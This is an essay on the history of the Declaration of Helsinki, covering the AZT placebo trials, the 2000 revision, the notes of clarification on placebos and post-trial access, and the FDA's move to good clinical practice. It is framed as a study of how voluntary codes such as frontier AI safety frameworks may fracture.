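# Why the Declaration of Helsinki fractured and what that predicts for AI safety commitments

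## The Declaration of Helsinki and how a voluntary code gains force

The Declaration of Helsinki is a short statement of ethical principles for medical research on people. The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted it in Helsinki in June 1964 and has revised it eight times, most recently in October 2024. It covers experiments on patients and healthy volunteers, and research on human tissue or medical data traceable to a particular person. Its principles deal with informed consent, weighing risks against benefits, review by an independent committee, the care a trial's comparison group receives, and publishing results.

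The Declaration is a voluntary code, a written set of rules that its adopters have no legal duty to accept. Since 2000, regulators and countries that once used the same text have followed different versions of it or replaced it. A code has fractured when parties who once shared it follow different texts or some follow none. AI companies and governments have written their own voluntary codes since 2023, and the Declaration's sixty-year history may offer hints about how such codes fare.

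The list of versions at the head of the World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* runs as follows.

| Year | Place of the assembly | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Helsinki | First adoption |
| 1975 | Tokyo | Revision |
| 1983 | Venice | Revision |
| 1989 | Hong Kong | Revision |
| 1996 | Somerset West, South Africa | Revision |
| 2000 | Edinburgh | Revision |
| 2002 | Washington | Note of clarification on paragraph 29 (placebos) |
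| 2004 | Tokyo | Note of clarification on paragraph 30 (treatment after the trial) |
| 2008 | Seoul | Revision |
| 2013 | Fortaleza, Brazil | Revision |
| 2024 | Helsinki | Revision |

The World Medical Association attached notes of clarification to disputed paragraphs of the Declaration without rewriting the paragraphs themselves. In the version in force until 2008 (World Medical Association, 2004), paragraphs 29 and 30 each refer to a note printed after the last paragraph. Anyone citing that version could quote either the paragraph on placebos or its note, which allowed trials that the paragraph, read alone, seemed to rule out.

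### Who may change the text

Physicians from 27 nations founded the World Medical Association in Paris in September 1947. In October 2026 its incoming president said it had 117 member national associations, with more than 10 million physicians in total (World Medical Association, 2026). Governments cannot join. The bylaws require each member association to be open to all licensed physicians in its country and free of government control, and they allow one member per country, with a narrow exception for separate customs territories (World Medical Association, 2023).

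Health ministries, drug regulators, drug companies and patients have no vote on the Declaration, and neither do the nurses and statisticians who help to run trials. Yet the preamble to the World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) extends its principles to every individual, team and organisation involved in medical research. Regulators' only formal role is to comment on drafts when the Association invites them, as it invited the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the 2008 revision.

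In the General Assembly, the annual meeting that adopts the Association's policies, each member association has one vote for every 10,000 physicians, or part of 10,000, for whom it has paid dues. An association that pays for 24,900 physicians therefore has three votes. Ordinary business needs a simple majority, but a declaration that the Council, the Association's board, has classed as a matter of medical ethics needs three-quarters of the delegates present and voting. Abstentions do not count, and an absent association cannot vote by proxy.

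Amending the Declaration requires a three-quarters majority, but the quorum is low. Delegates need to represent only a fifth of the associations entitled to vote and a fifth of all possible votes, so delegates holding 15% of the possible votes could rewrite the Declaration. Actual attendance is well above that minimum. The World Medical Association (2025) counted 54 national associations at its October 2025 assembly in Porto, which is still under half of the present membership. That assembly also adopted two governance documents that the Association's summary doesn't name, so some details of the 2023 rules may have changed.

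A proposal usually starts with a member association or one of the Association's standing committees. The Medical Ethics Committee considers it and may send it to the national associations for comment. The Council then approves, amends, postpones or rejects it, and an approved text goes to the Assembly for a vote. Under the operating procedures of the World Medical Association (2024), the Association must review each declaration at least every ten years, and an adopted text "should represent a general consensus among national member associations". The procedures don't define consensus, and the three-quarters vote is the only test of it that can stop a text.

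A revision can win a three-quarters majority without reaching general consensus. Kuroyanagi, a lawyer whom the Association allowed to attend the drafting on behalf of the Japan Medical Association, described the process in *On the 2008 Revisions to the WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2009). The 2008 text won the required three-quarters majority despite sustained opposition from Brazil and South Africa. Whether that counts as a general consensus depends on how much weight one gives to who disagreed, as well as how many did.

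Consultation has become much broader than the written procedure requires. The World Medical Association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) lists two public comment periods for the latest revision, comments from 110 partners (members included) and eight meetings, including one in São Paulo on placebos and one in Johannesburg on access to treatment after a trial. The written procedure provides only for comments from member associations, and only if a committee or the Council asks for them. When comparing codes, a code's revision procedure means the rules on who may change the text, by what vote, and with what notice and consultation.

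### Where the force comes from

The Association cannot punish a researcher who breaks the Declaration. Its disciplinary process begins when one member association complains about another, and any penalty falls on the member association. A member that openly rejected the Declaration might conceivably face such a complaint, but a drug company, hospital or government could not. The bylaws oblige members to promote the Association's work, answer its questionnaires and keep the Council informed, but do not list applying the Declaration at home as an obligation.

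Penalties for breaking a voluntary code have to come from outside parties, such as regulators, courts, journals or customers. An enforcement hook is a rule that one of these parties uses to impose such penalties. The Declaration has four main ones.

Drug regulators probably have the most power to enforce the Declaration. A company cannot sell a new drug without a regulator's approval, and the regulator decides which trials it will accept as evidence. If the regulator accepts only trials that conform to the Declaration, a company that ignores it risks wasting a trial that may have cost many millions. The FDA imposed this condition on certain trials run outside the United States until 2008, when it switched to a different standard.

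Ethics committees act earlier, before a study begins. The World Medical Association wrote independent review committees into the Declaration in 1975, and by the 2004 version it also expected every research protocol (the written plan of a study) to indicate compliance with the Declaration's principles. A committee can refuse a study that falls short. The ethics committee of Haliç University in Turkey includes a copy of the Declaration among its application forms, with spaces for the researchers to sign and date it. Signing takes little effort, and the signature's value depends on whether the committee checks the study afterwards.

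Journals can help enforce the Declaration, but only after participants have been through the trial. In the 2004 version, the Association asked journals not to publish reports of experiments that departed from the Declaration's principles, and the European Association of Science Editors endorses the 2024 text. Refusing publication hurts a company less than an academic whose career depends on papers, because the company can still submit its data to a regulator.

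A national legislature can go further and name the Declaration in a statute or copy parts of it, so that courts can treat some breaches as illegal. The European Union did something similar in 2005, with a directive that tied clinical trials to the 1996 version. But national law can also conflict with the code. In 1997 the American Medical Association proposed abolishing the Declaration's distinction between research combined with treatment and purely scientific research. Erwin Deutsch, a Göttingen law professor who advised the German Medical Association, objected that European statutes rested on that distinction. France, for example, made researchers strictly liable for injuries in purely scientific studies but only presumed them at fault in studies that might benefit the patient. The World Medical Association withdrew the American draft, then largely dropped the distinction in 2000 anyway.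 It had also written into the text that no national rule should reduce the Declaration's protections, but it could not make a parliament comply.

Much of the later trouble arose because the Association controls the wording of the newest Declaration, but the bodies that cite the Declaration in their rules decide which version those rules refer to. The Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees' *Declaration of Helsinki* links to the Association's page, so Norwegian researchers who follow the link reach a new text as soon as the Association posts it. The European directive cited the version from a specific year, so a later vote in the Assembly could not change which version it referred to.

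### Placebos, active controls and treatment after the trial

Most of the disputes have concerned two clauses that need some background. A trial usually compares people who receive a new treatment with a comparison group. That group can receive a placebo control, which is an inactive treatment such as a pill that looks like the drug but contains none of it, or an active control, which is an existing effective treatment.

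Suppose a company has a new drug for high blood pressure, a condition for which good drugs already exist. A placebo-controlled trial can show whether the new drug works at all, and it usually needs fewer patients, because the difference between a working drug and a placebo is larger than the difference between two working drugs. But patients in the comparison group go without a treatment that would have helped them. An active-controlled trial gives that group an existing drug instead, and it answers the question a doctor is likely to ask, which is whether the new drug is better than the existing one. If the two groups do equally well, however, that can mean either that both drugs worked or that neither did in this trial.

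Giving trial participants a placebo draws little objection when no effective treatment exists, but it is harder to judge when one exists and the participants could not otherwise get it. In the 1990s, placebo-controlled trials in developing countries tested whether a short course of the drug AZT could stop mothers from passing HIV to their babies. Those trials set off the dispute that led to the 2000 revision of the Declaration.

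Post-trial access is the supply of a treatment to trial participants after the trial ends. Someone with a chronic illness may do well on an experimental drug for a year and then lose it when the study closes, perhaps in a country where nobody sells it. Under paragraph 30 of the 2000 text, every patient "should be assured of access" to the best treatments the study identified.

That sentence is also ambiguous, meaning that parties can accept it while reading it differently, whether or not anyone intended this. It names no payer and sets no time limit. A drug company could read it as the national health service's responsibility, and a health ministry could read it as the company's. Such wording may well help a text win the three-quarters majority it needs, but it causes difficulty later, when a regulator or an ethics committee has to decide whether a particular study complies.

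### How a code can split

Codes can fracture in several ways, some much easier to see than others. One way is freezing, which means continuing to cite an old version of a code after it has been revised, as the European Union did with the 1996 text. Both the old and new versions are called the "Declaration of Helsinki", so a casual reader may not notice that people citing it mean different documents.

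Replacement goes further, because the adopter drops the code and cites a rival standard, meaning any other text that can serve in its place. This requires a suitable text, which the FDA had in the guidelines known as good clinical practice.

A country may instead adopt a stricter national rule, as Brazil did on placebos. The Declaration doesn't forbid this, since the Association objected only to national rules that reduce protection. This is still fracture, because researchers in different countries then work from different texts, and a trial that one country permits may not be allowed in another. The split is not necessarily bad, and people who think the international text is too lax will welcome it.

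Quiet neglect occurs when an adopter keeps endorsing the code but has stopped applying it or never did. It leaves no document behind, so counts of splits that rely on published rules miss it and probably make codes look healthier than they are.

A member openly withdraws from the World Medical Association by writing to its secretary general, and the resignation takes effect on receipt. The Canadian Medical Association resigned in 2018, after an incoming president of the world body gave a speech with plagiarised passages, and the Assembly readmitted it in 2025. The dispute was not about research ethics. Canadian researchers still had to meet the requirements of their own regulators and ethics committees throughout, so membership of the body that writes a code and adherence to the code can change independently.

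These categories overlap, and a party can move from one to another. The FDA, for example, used the 1989 version for years before it replaced the Declaration altogether.

### Frontier models and safety frameworks

The AI codes concern frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. A safety framework is a company's published policy on testing these models for severe risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or acting outside human control, and on responding to those risks. Most frameworks contain risk thresholds, levels of capability or risk at which the company has committed to a stated response, such as tighter security or a delayed release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. Their motives were surely mixed. Few laws dealt with frontier models, governments wanted some assurance,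 and a voluntary promise is less of a burden on a company than a statute and may help to delay one. A promise that competitors also make gives each company some comfort that it will not bear the expense of caution alone. Several of the companies' leaders had also warned publicly that the technology could be catastrophic, so promising nothing would have been awkward. Each company writes its own framework and can revise it without a vote by the others.

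## The disputed clauses on placebos and post-trial access, 1997 to 2004

### The AZT trials

In 1994 a trial in the United States and France showed that the drug AZT, or zidovudine, could cut the risk of a mother with HIV passing the virus to her baby by two-thirds, from 22.6% to 7.6%, according to *CDC/Thai Vertical Transmission Results Silence Critics*, a report by the Treatment Action Group, an American AIDS campaign group. The women took AZT by mouth five times a day, starting between the 14th and 34th weeks of pregnancy, and received it through a drip during labour. Their babies then took it for six weeks. The course cost about $800 per patient and became standard care in the United States the same year, but most poor countries could neither pay for it nor deliver it, since many women there did not see a doctor until late in pregnancy.

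A panel convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended testing a simpler course against a placebo. *Ethics in international health research*, a 2002 article in the WHO's bulletin, reports that 18 trials followed, 15 of which had a placebo group. *Clinical trials in developing countries* (1998) reports that at least nine received American government money.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran one of these trials in Bangkok with Thailand's health ministry and Mahidol University. The CDC's *Administration of Zidovudine During Late Pregnancy and Delivery* (1998) gives the first results. The trial enrolled 397 women at two hospitals, none of whom breastfed. About half took AZT twice a day from the 36th week and every three hours during labour, and the rest took a placebo. Seventeen babies in the AZT group and 35 in the placebo group had HIV, which gave estimated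 transmission rates of 9.2% and 18.6%. The short course of AZT, which cost about $50, roughly halved the risk, though with so few infections the true reduction could have been anywhere from 15% to 71%. The final analysis, *Short-Course Zidovudine for Perinatal HIV-1 Transmission in Bangkok, Thailand* (1999), put the rates at 9.4% and 18.9%.

Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the American consumer group Public Citizen, had attacked the trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 1997, before these results came out. They argued that researchers from a country with an effective treatment must not withhold it from anyone in their trials, and that the trials could have compared the short course with the long one instead of a placebo. In a letter to the US health secretary, Public Citizen projected a toll of up to 1,002 infant deaths across nine American-funded trials. In Bangkok,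 the placebo group had 18 more infected children than the AZT group.

Angell, in *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, an editorial in the same issue of the journal, based her case on the Declaration of Helsinki, which assured every patient in a study, including those in the comparison group, of the "best proven" treatment. She argued that the trials' defenders had quietly replaced "best" with "local". She also brought up the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed untreated syphilis in 412 poor African-American men from 1932 to 1972, continuing long after penicillin could have cured them. Its defenders had argued that the men would have gone without treatment anyway, and Angell was mainly comparing this excuse with the similar one made for the newer trials. The studies themselves were far from equivalent, because the Tuskegee researchers deceived their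 subjects, whereas the women in Bangkok gave written consent.

The heads of the CDC and of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which also sponsored trials, replied that women at the trial sites normally received no preventive treatment. *Ethical Issues in International Research* (2001), a report by the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a US government advisory body, gives the defence in full. According to this defence, women in the placebo group were no worse off than if the trial had never happened, and a placebo trial needed fewer people and finished sooner. A comparison with the $800 course would have been of little use to poor countries because they could not afford it, whereas governments could supply a cheap course once a trial had shown that it worked.

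The Bangkok results gave defenders of the placebo trials some new evidence. The transmission rate was 18.6% in the placebo group, but it had been 24.2% among untreated women at the same hospitals in 1993 and 1994, and the CDC could not explain the drop. If the researchers had given every woman the short course and compared the results with the older rate, a useless drug would have seemed to prevent nearly a quarter of infections.

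In October 2000, the critics got their evidence from a trial in Thailand in which every woman received AZT. Marc Lallemant, who ran the trial, had resisted what Lurie and Wolfe described as NIH pressure to add a placebo group. His team compared four combinations of longer and shorter treatment for mother and baby. In *Shortened Zidovudine Regimens to Prevent Mother-to-Child Transmission of HIV Type 1* (2000), the team reported that it had dropped the shortest combination after the first interim analysis and found the other three equally effective. Public Citizen's press release *New England Journal of Medicine Study Proves Mother-Infant HIV Prevention Trials Could* (2000) presented this as proof that placebos had been unnecessary.

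That seems about half right. Lallemant's trial showed clearly which shorter courses matched the full one, without leaving any mother untreated. But a health ministry that could afford only the shortest course would have learned just that it was worse than the full one. To find out how much better it was than no treatment, the ministry would have had to rely on older figures for untreated women, the same figures that had shifted in Bangkok.

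Both sides mostly argued about trial design and took the price of AZT as given. *Racist exploitation or exploitation of racism?*, an essay in an Indian ethics journal, objected that treatments existed but were unaffordable. If the "local standard of care" only reflects a drug's price, the claim that a placebo group is no worse off is still true, but it carries less moral weight.

### Two failed drafts

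The Declaration's wording helped prolong the dispute. "Best proven" could mean the best treatment proven anywhere in the world or the best available where the trial took place. In October 1996 the World Medical Association had added a sentence accepting placebos where no proven treatment existed. Kuroyanagi traces the addition to the Association's then president, an Australian, and isn't sure that she meant it to restrict placebos.

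The American Medical Association put its rewrite before the World Medical Association's Council in May 1997. The draft ended the distinction between research combined with treatment and purely scientific research, and it loosened the rules on comparison groups. It required "appropriate" rather than "best proven" care, and only for the parts of a patient's care unrelated to the treatment under study. It also allowed a placebo whenever a scientifically and ethically sound protocol justified it. European associations and the Japanese objected mainly to losing the distinction, while Canada and Israel broadly approved of the draft. In hindsight, Kuroyanagi suspects that the placebo rules were the Americans' real aim and that the distinction was a side issue.

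After the Council withdrew that draft in April 1998, the Association brought in Robert Levine, a Yale professor of medicine who had sat on the WHO panel behind the AZT trials. His draft of March 1999 promised that no patient in a trial would lose access to the best proven treatment "that would otherwise be available to him or her". This would have given nothing to a pregnant woman in Bangkok, who could not otherwise have had the $800 course. In trials measuring death or disability, Levine also required genuine uncertainty among experts about which of the treatments being compared was better. The AZT trials met this requirement because experts were unsure whether a short course would beat a placebo, even though a treatment outside the trials had already beaten both. For milder outcomes, his draft allowed placebos on grounds of efficiency alone.

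Lurie and Wolfe wrote the Association a scathing letter that month. Legal scholars meeting in Göttingen sent a list of 20 points, many about the old distinction, which Levine had also dropped. At the Medical Ethics Committee's meeting in Santiago in April 1999, nearly half the members opposed the draft, and the workgroup withdrew it.

### Edinburgh, October 2000

A new, smaller workgroup under Nancy Dickey, the American Medical Association's president, produced a first draft in May 2000 and three more by the autumn. The workgroup kept the form of the old text as closely as it could but abolished the distinction the Europeans wanted to keep. By the time the General Assembly met in Edinburgh in October, the argument had moved almost entirely to placebos and what participants should receive after a trial, and Brazil and South Africa would not give way on either point.

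According to Kuroyanagi, the Medical Ethics Committee reconvened on the evening before the Assembly and was still deadlocked after 11:30 p.m. It took a break and asked the workgroup to write a final draft from what members had said so far. Near midnight, in dim lighting, the committee approved the eighth version from PowerPoint slides, with no time to study the wording. The vote was unanimous among those still in the room.

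Forster, Emanuel and Grady (2001), three bioethicists at the NIH, complained that outsiders had only two weeks to comment on the final proposed version before the vote, and blamed the rush for imprecise and conflicting provisions. The NIH was a sponsor of the AZT trials, so they weren't neutral on the placebo question. Public Citizen's *Letter Opposing Proposed Changes to Declaration of Helsinki* (2003), which took the opposite side, described a more or less open process in which hundreds of people had commented on three successive drafts. These accounts are compatible, because the issues had been debated publicly for a long time but there was little time to comment on the wording that the Assembly adopted.

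Paragraph 29 of the new text said that researchers should test a new method against the "best current" methods. A second sentence allowed them to give the comparison group a placebo, or nothing, if no proven method exists. In *Revising the Declaration of Helsinki*, a short article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, Kao (2001) interpreted this as a ban on placebos wherever a proven treatment exists, and most readers agreed. But the sentence only states when placebos are allowed, so the ban has to be inferred.

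The change from "best proven" to "best current" also left open whether "best" meant the best anywhere or the best available locally. The Association's secretary general indicated publicly that the drafters meant anywhere in the world. Forster and colleagues replied that the wording did not make this clear. They also pointed out that the paragraph seemed to outlaw a common and fairly harmless kind of trial, in which every patient receives the standard drug and half also receive the new drug, while the other half also receive a placebo. No patient goes without treatment, but the new drug isn't tested against the best current method, and a placebo is used even though a proven method exists.

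Others thought the text was clear enough. The Association's survey of reactions, *The International Response to Helsinki VI*, mentions two articles in a single issue of an Indian journal, one calling the provisions problematic and the other calling them "not ambiguous" and protective of participants.

The placebo sentence had also changed little in substance since 1996, as Kuroyanagi notes. Much of the American anger in 2001 was therefore about a rule that had been in the Declaration for over four years. The FDA had never had to follow it because it was still working from the 1989 version.

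### Why researchers want placebos

Suppose that a drug helps 60% of patients with some illness and a placebo helps 40%. A company that wants to know how many patients it needs in each group can use a standard formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who improve in each group, and d is the difference the trial has to detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% two-sided test, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If 60% improve in one group and 40% in the other, the square bracket is 0.48 and d is 0.2, so the company needs about 95 patients per group, or 190 in all.

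Now suppose the company compares its new drug with an existing one that also helps 60% of patients. No trial can prove two drugs exactly equal, so the company sets a margin and tries to show that its drug is no more than 10 points worse, which would preserve at least half of the existing drug's benefit over placebo. The bracket is still 0.48, but d is now 0.1. Halving d quadruples the number of patients, so the company needs about 377 per group, or 754 in all. The new drug passes if the results rule out a shortfall of 10 points or more.

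The extra patients add expense and time, but a more serious problem is that drugs that work in general do not work in every trial. The patients may have had mild illness and would have recovered anyway, many may have skipped doses, or the doctors may have measured improvement crudely. Suppose that, for such a reason, only 40% improved on the existing drug, the same as on placebo, and that the new drug is ineffective, so 40% improved on it too. Because 0.4 × 0.6 equals 0.6 × 0.4, the formula gives the same answer as before, and the ineffective drug has about an 80% chance of passing as "no worse". Against a placebo, it would have looked significantly better only about one time in forty.

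Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to tell a working drug from a useless one. A trial that compares two active drugs and finds no difference between them can't demonstrate this ability from its own results. *Ethical principles and placebo-controlled trials* (Skierka and Michels, 2018) describes two camps, the "placebo orthodox" and the "active-control orthodox", and says the case for placebos rests mainly on this point. The placebo camp also argues that placebo trials can be smaller and so expose fewer people to an unproven drug, and that a patient can reasonably put up with passing discomfort, though not with a risk of death or lasting damage.

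Supporters of active controls start with the patients who receive the placebo. In the example, 38 of those 95 would improve, compared with 57 on the existing drug, so 19 people miss out on help that their doctors could have given them. For hay fever, that may be acceptable in exchange for a reliable answer. If the outcome is survival, 19 people die so that the trial can be smaller. Supporters of active controls hold that a doctor's duty to her patient outweighs what society might learn, and that an active control gives doctors a more useful comparison. Angell made the same case through equipoise, the requirement that investigators have no good reason to think one arm of a trial better than another. A placebo group fails that requirement whenever a proven treatment exists.

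Forster and colleagues also cite the ethicist Benjamin Freedman, who accepted placebos where cost kept patients from freely getting the best treatment. A society has to choose which treatments to pay for, so its citizens have no right to every one of them, and a trial that withholds an unfunded treatment takes away nothing they were owed. This argument seems sound about what a government owes its citizens, but it is a weaker defence of a rich foreign sponsor, which could provide the treatment to a few hundred women without affecting any national budget.

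The case for using a placebo in a particular trial depends largely on how badly patients fare without treatment and how reliably the existing drug works, neither of which paragraph 29 took into account. If the existing drug consistently saves lives in trials, assay sensitivity is a minor concern and a placebo could do great harm. If the illness is mild and the drug works inconsistently, assay sensitivity is a greater concern and a placebo is less harmful.

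### The "or" in the 2002 note

In March 2001 the Association co-sponsored a conference in Pretoria, where participants asked for further discussion of placebos, and that spring it announced a working group to revisit the placebo paragraph. A note of clarification was circulating by the end of the year, and the General Assembly adopted it in Washington in 2002. Public Citizen blamed the note on pressure from drug companies, the FDA and the NIH. It was a party to the dispute, but the industry's reaction fits its account. *The International Response to Helsinki VI* records that two researchers at the drug company Merck, writing in December 2001, accepted that the note had dealt with their problem with paragraph 29.

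The note began by reaffirming that researchers must take extreme care with placebos and should in general use them only where no proven therapy exists. It then allowed a placebo, even where a proven therapy was available, in two circumstances:

- where "compelling and scientifically sound methodological reasons" make it necessary for determining whether a treatment is effective or safe; or
- where the treatment is for a minor condition and patients on placebo face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm.

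The word "or" means that either circumstance is enough. The limit on harm applies only to the item on minor conditions. A sponsor with a good methodological reason did not have to show that the condition was minor or that patients on placebo would be safe.

A sponsor might test a new drug for a dangerous heart condition, where existing drugs save some patients but have performed erratically in past trials. Assay sensitivity is then a real concern, so the sponsor has a sound methodological reason for a placebo group. On the plain wording of the note, that could be acceptable even though some patients on placebo would probably die. If the drafters had written "and" instead of "or", the note would not have allowed the trial, because the condition is not minor and the harm is irreversible.

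As a safeguard, the note's last sentence required researchers to follow the rest of the Declaration and stressed ethical and scientific review. The rest of the Declaration put the well-being of the research subject above the interests of science and society, so an ethics committee could have refused the heart trial. But it would have been relying on a general principle against a specific permission, and a sponsor's lawyers would have had the easier argument. The note arguably also permitted the AZT trials that began the dispute, since the unexplained gap between 24.2% and 18.6% is as good a methodological reason for a placebo as any. In 2008 the Association required placebo trials justified on methodological grounds to meet the limit on harm as well.

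Kuroyanagi observes that the note changed the meaning of paragraph 29 and finds it odd that nobody objected to the resolution at the time. The clause went through five wordings in six years, counting the two failed drafts.

| Text | Care for the comparison group | When a placebo is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 version | "Best proven" method | No proven method exists |
| American draft, 1997 | "Appropriate" care for matters outside the study treatment | A sound protocol justifies it |
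| Levine draft, 1999 | Best proven method that the patient could otherwise get | A sound protocol justifies it; where the outcome is death or disability, experts must also be genuinely uncertain |
| Paragraph 29, 2000 | "Best current" methods | No proven method exists |
| Note of 2002 | As in 2000 | Also for compelling methodological reasons, *or* for a minor condition without added risk of serious harm |

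### Paragraph 30 and the 2004 note

Paragraph 30 came out of the same late-night bargaining. The old Declaration had assured every patient, including those in the comparison group, of the best proven treatment during a study. The draft that went to Edinburgh included a reworked version of that sentence, which assured them of proven treatment "at the conclusion of study" instead. Kuroyanagi calls this promise of post-trial access an unexpected by-product of the fight over placebos.

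Sponsors had several reasons to fear the paragraph, most obviously its unlimited cost. A one-year trial of a diabetes drug might enroll 500 participants in a country where nobody sells the drug. If the drug works and participants live another 20 years on average, the paragraph, taken literally, commits somebody to providing 10,000 patient-years of treatment in exchange for 500 patient-years of data. The paragraph doesn't specify who must pay, and the company is the easiest party for a court, journalist or ethics committee to find.

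A trial ends months or years before a regulator approves the drug, and companies also argued that they couldn't guarantee a supply in the meantime (Kurihara, Greco and colleagues, 2024, *Vulnerability, social value and the equitable sharing of benefits from research*). Some lawyers feared that the sentence would give participants enforceable rights. Kuroyanagi, himself a lawyer, disagreed. He read the paragraph as an aspiration too abstract to create legal duties, and considered it quite usable as such.

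The World Medical Association's *Clarification on Declaration of Helsinki* (2004) summarises the objection that requiring post-trial access was unrealistic and would deter sponsors from starting needed research. Others, especially from developing countries, thought that sponsors could and should provide it.

Lurie and Wolfe argued in their 2003 letter that the companies had exaggerated the cost. In the AZT trials, for instance, each baby was either infected or not by the time the study ended, so no further drug was needed to prevent transmission. Many other trials deal with temporary illnesses or relief of symptoms. In rich countries with national health insurance, the paragraph would only require companies to supply the drug until it was approved, which they often did already, sometimes free. The letter's answer was weaker for chronic illness in countries without such insurance. It described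 the harm to patients who lose a drug that has stabilised them, but did not estimate the cost of continuing to supply it.

The letter responded to a draft note that the Association was due to consider in Helsinki in September 2003. As Public Citizen described it, the draft made access depend on at least four conditions: the treatment had to be superior to the alternatives, supported by other trials, approved by the appropriate authorities and suitable for the particular patient. Lurie and Wolfe thought the last condition too obvious to need stating. The approval condition was far more damaging, because a drug is almost never approved when its trial ends, so the duty would almost never apply. Lurie and Wolfe also noted that four of the five workgroup members came from the United States, Canada, Germany and France, and that South Africa was the only developing country represented.

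The World Medical Association did not adopt that draft. Its new *Workgroup Report on the Revision of Paragraph 30*, issued in January 2004, instead recommended leaving the paragraph as it was. Public Citizen welcomed this but opposed two accompanying proposals, a preamble to the Declaration and a note of clarification. The General Assembly in Tokyo chose the note that October.

In the note, the Association reaffirmed a "position" that it had not stated in paragraph 30. Researchers planning a study had to identify participants' post-trial access to whatever the study found beneficial "or access to other appropriate care", and describe the arrangements in the protocol so that an ethics committee could consider them.

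The paragraph had promised patients access to treatment after the trial, but the note required researchers only to write a plan for it. Another "or" in the note allowed other care instead, so a sponsor could comply by arranging for participants to return to the local clinic, provided that the protocol described this and the committee thought it appropriate. Where that clinic had no effective drug, participants might leave the trial with only the care they had before. No one had to guarantee access, and the note still did not specify who would pay.

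Kuroyanagi judges that the note "completely eviscerates" the paragraph and goes beyond interpretation. Kurihara and colleagues call it a downgrade, and attribute it partly to the Association's view that the state, not the individual researcher, has the duty to provide access after a trial. These criticisms are fair in that the note weakened the promise, but the original paragraph had no mechanism to enforce it. An ethics committee can refuse permission before a trial starts, but has little leverage over the sponsor by the end. A committee willing to reject weak access plans could therefore have got more for participants from the note than from the paragraph, though it would have had to decide for itself which plans were too weak.

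Both notes weakened the text above them. Public Citizen had complained in 2003 that such clarifications always weakened the text and always came at the urging of the American government and the drug industry. Nobody had proposed one to tighten informed consent, for example. The Association could have amended the paragraphs openly, and Kuroyanagi thinks this would have been better, at least for paragraph 30. He explains that its leaders wanted to avoid reviving the conflict between rich and poor countries and hoped it would ease with time. The Council did not formally take up a rewrite until May 2007.

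## How regulators in the United States and Europe treated the revisions

While the World Medical Association was adding notes to its 2000 revision of the Declaration, drug regulators had to work out whether that revision applied to the trials they reviewed. This depended mostly on how officials had worded their references to the Declaration years earlier.

### The old American rule

The FDA applied the Declaration only to foreign trials conducted without an investigational new drug application, or IND. A company must file an IND before giving an unapproved drug to people in the United States, so that the FDA can examine its plans before the trial starts. Trials abroad don't need one, though many companies file anyway. Without an IND, the FDA might not hear about a foreign trial until the company applied to sell the drug. Trials in the United States had separate regulations and did not have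 to follow the Declaration.

The American rule that enforced the Declaration therefore covered a fairly small share of trials. The FDA's *Human Subject Protection* (2008), the regulation that eventually removed it, estimates that companies started about 3,250 trials a year under INDs and that as many as 15% of the trials in applications for new drugs had no IND. If the 3,250 made up the other 85%, there were about 3,825 trials in all, and about 575 fell under the Declaration rule. Since 15% was an upper figure, the true number may have been lower.

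A trial in this group had to follow the 1989 Declaration or the law of the country where it took place, whichever protected participants more, and the company had to explain how it had done so. If national law was stricter, a company that broke it risked its American application as well as the local penalties.

The FDA's *Acceptance of Foreign Clinical Studies* (2001), a guidance document, gives the history of the agency's adoptions. For drugs, the FDA adopted the 1964 version in 1975, replaced it with the 1975 version in 1981, and moved in 1991 to the 1989 version, which it printed in full in its regulation. It used the 1983 version in a separate 1986 rule for medical devices, which it then left unchanged. It never adopted the 1996 version for either, so at the time of the Edinburgh vote in October 2000 it was still applying the 1989 version to drugs and the 1983 version to devices.

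The FDA issued the guidance in March 2001 to make clear that the vote "did not change FDA regulations". Lurie and Wolfe called this an evasion in Public Citizen's *Letter Urging FDA Not to Undermine the Declaration of Helsinki*, their comment on the FDA's later proposal. The FDA was legally correct, since a regulation that reproduces a text changes only when the agency amends the regulation, and the agency had always worked that way. But it had updated the drug rule twice before and chose not to this time.

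### The switch to good clinical practice

In June 2004, the FDA's *Human Subject Protection* proposed dropping the Declaration altogether. The agency argued that standards for protecting participants had developed since 1991, and that the Declaration condemned badly run trials without explaining how to run a good one. It also objected that the World Medical Association could change the text without the FDA's agreement, possibly making it inconsistent with American law and confusing companies about what they had to do.

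The FDA replaced the Declaration with good clinical practice (GCP), a standard for designing, running and reporting trials so that the data are credible and the participants are protected. The best-known statement of GCP is the E6 guideline, completed in 1996 by the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH). The ICH was a joint project of the drug regulators and drug industries of the United States, Europe and Japan. The FDA published its final rule on 28 April 2008, and it took effect on 27 October, the same month the World Medical Association adopted its next revision of the Declaration in Seoul.

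The rule requires an independent ethics committee to approve a trial before it starts and to keep reviewing it. Participants must give informed consent, with a narrow exception for life-threatening emergencies, and the FDA must be able to inspect the site. In its application, the company has to describe how it obtained consent, monitored the trial and trained the investigators, and whether it paid participants. If a trial does not meet the requirements, the FDA will not count it as evidence that the drug works, but it will still examine the data for signs of danger.

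The FDA received 32 comments on its proposal. Supporters liked having the same kind of standard for foreign and American trials. Four opponents argued that the Association's power to amend the Declaration was no reason to drop it, since a revision could not override American law and the FDA had already said it was using the 1989 text. The agency replied that citing an outdated version was confusing and would grow more confusing over time. It said that amending the regulation after each revision would be burdensome, and impossible if a revision conflicted with American law.

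Several opponents suspected that the real objection was to paragraphs 29 and 30, on placebos and post-trial access. The FDA's answer largely confirmed this. The agency wrote that it could not endorse the 2000 version because paragraph 29 would hold trials to a different standard from the "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that American law requires, and because paragraph 30 raised questions of health policy outside its job of checking that drugs are safe and effective.

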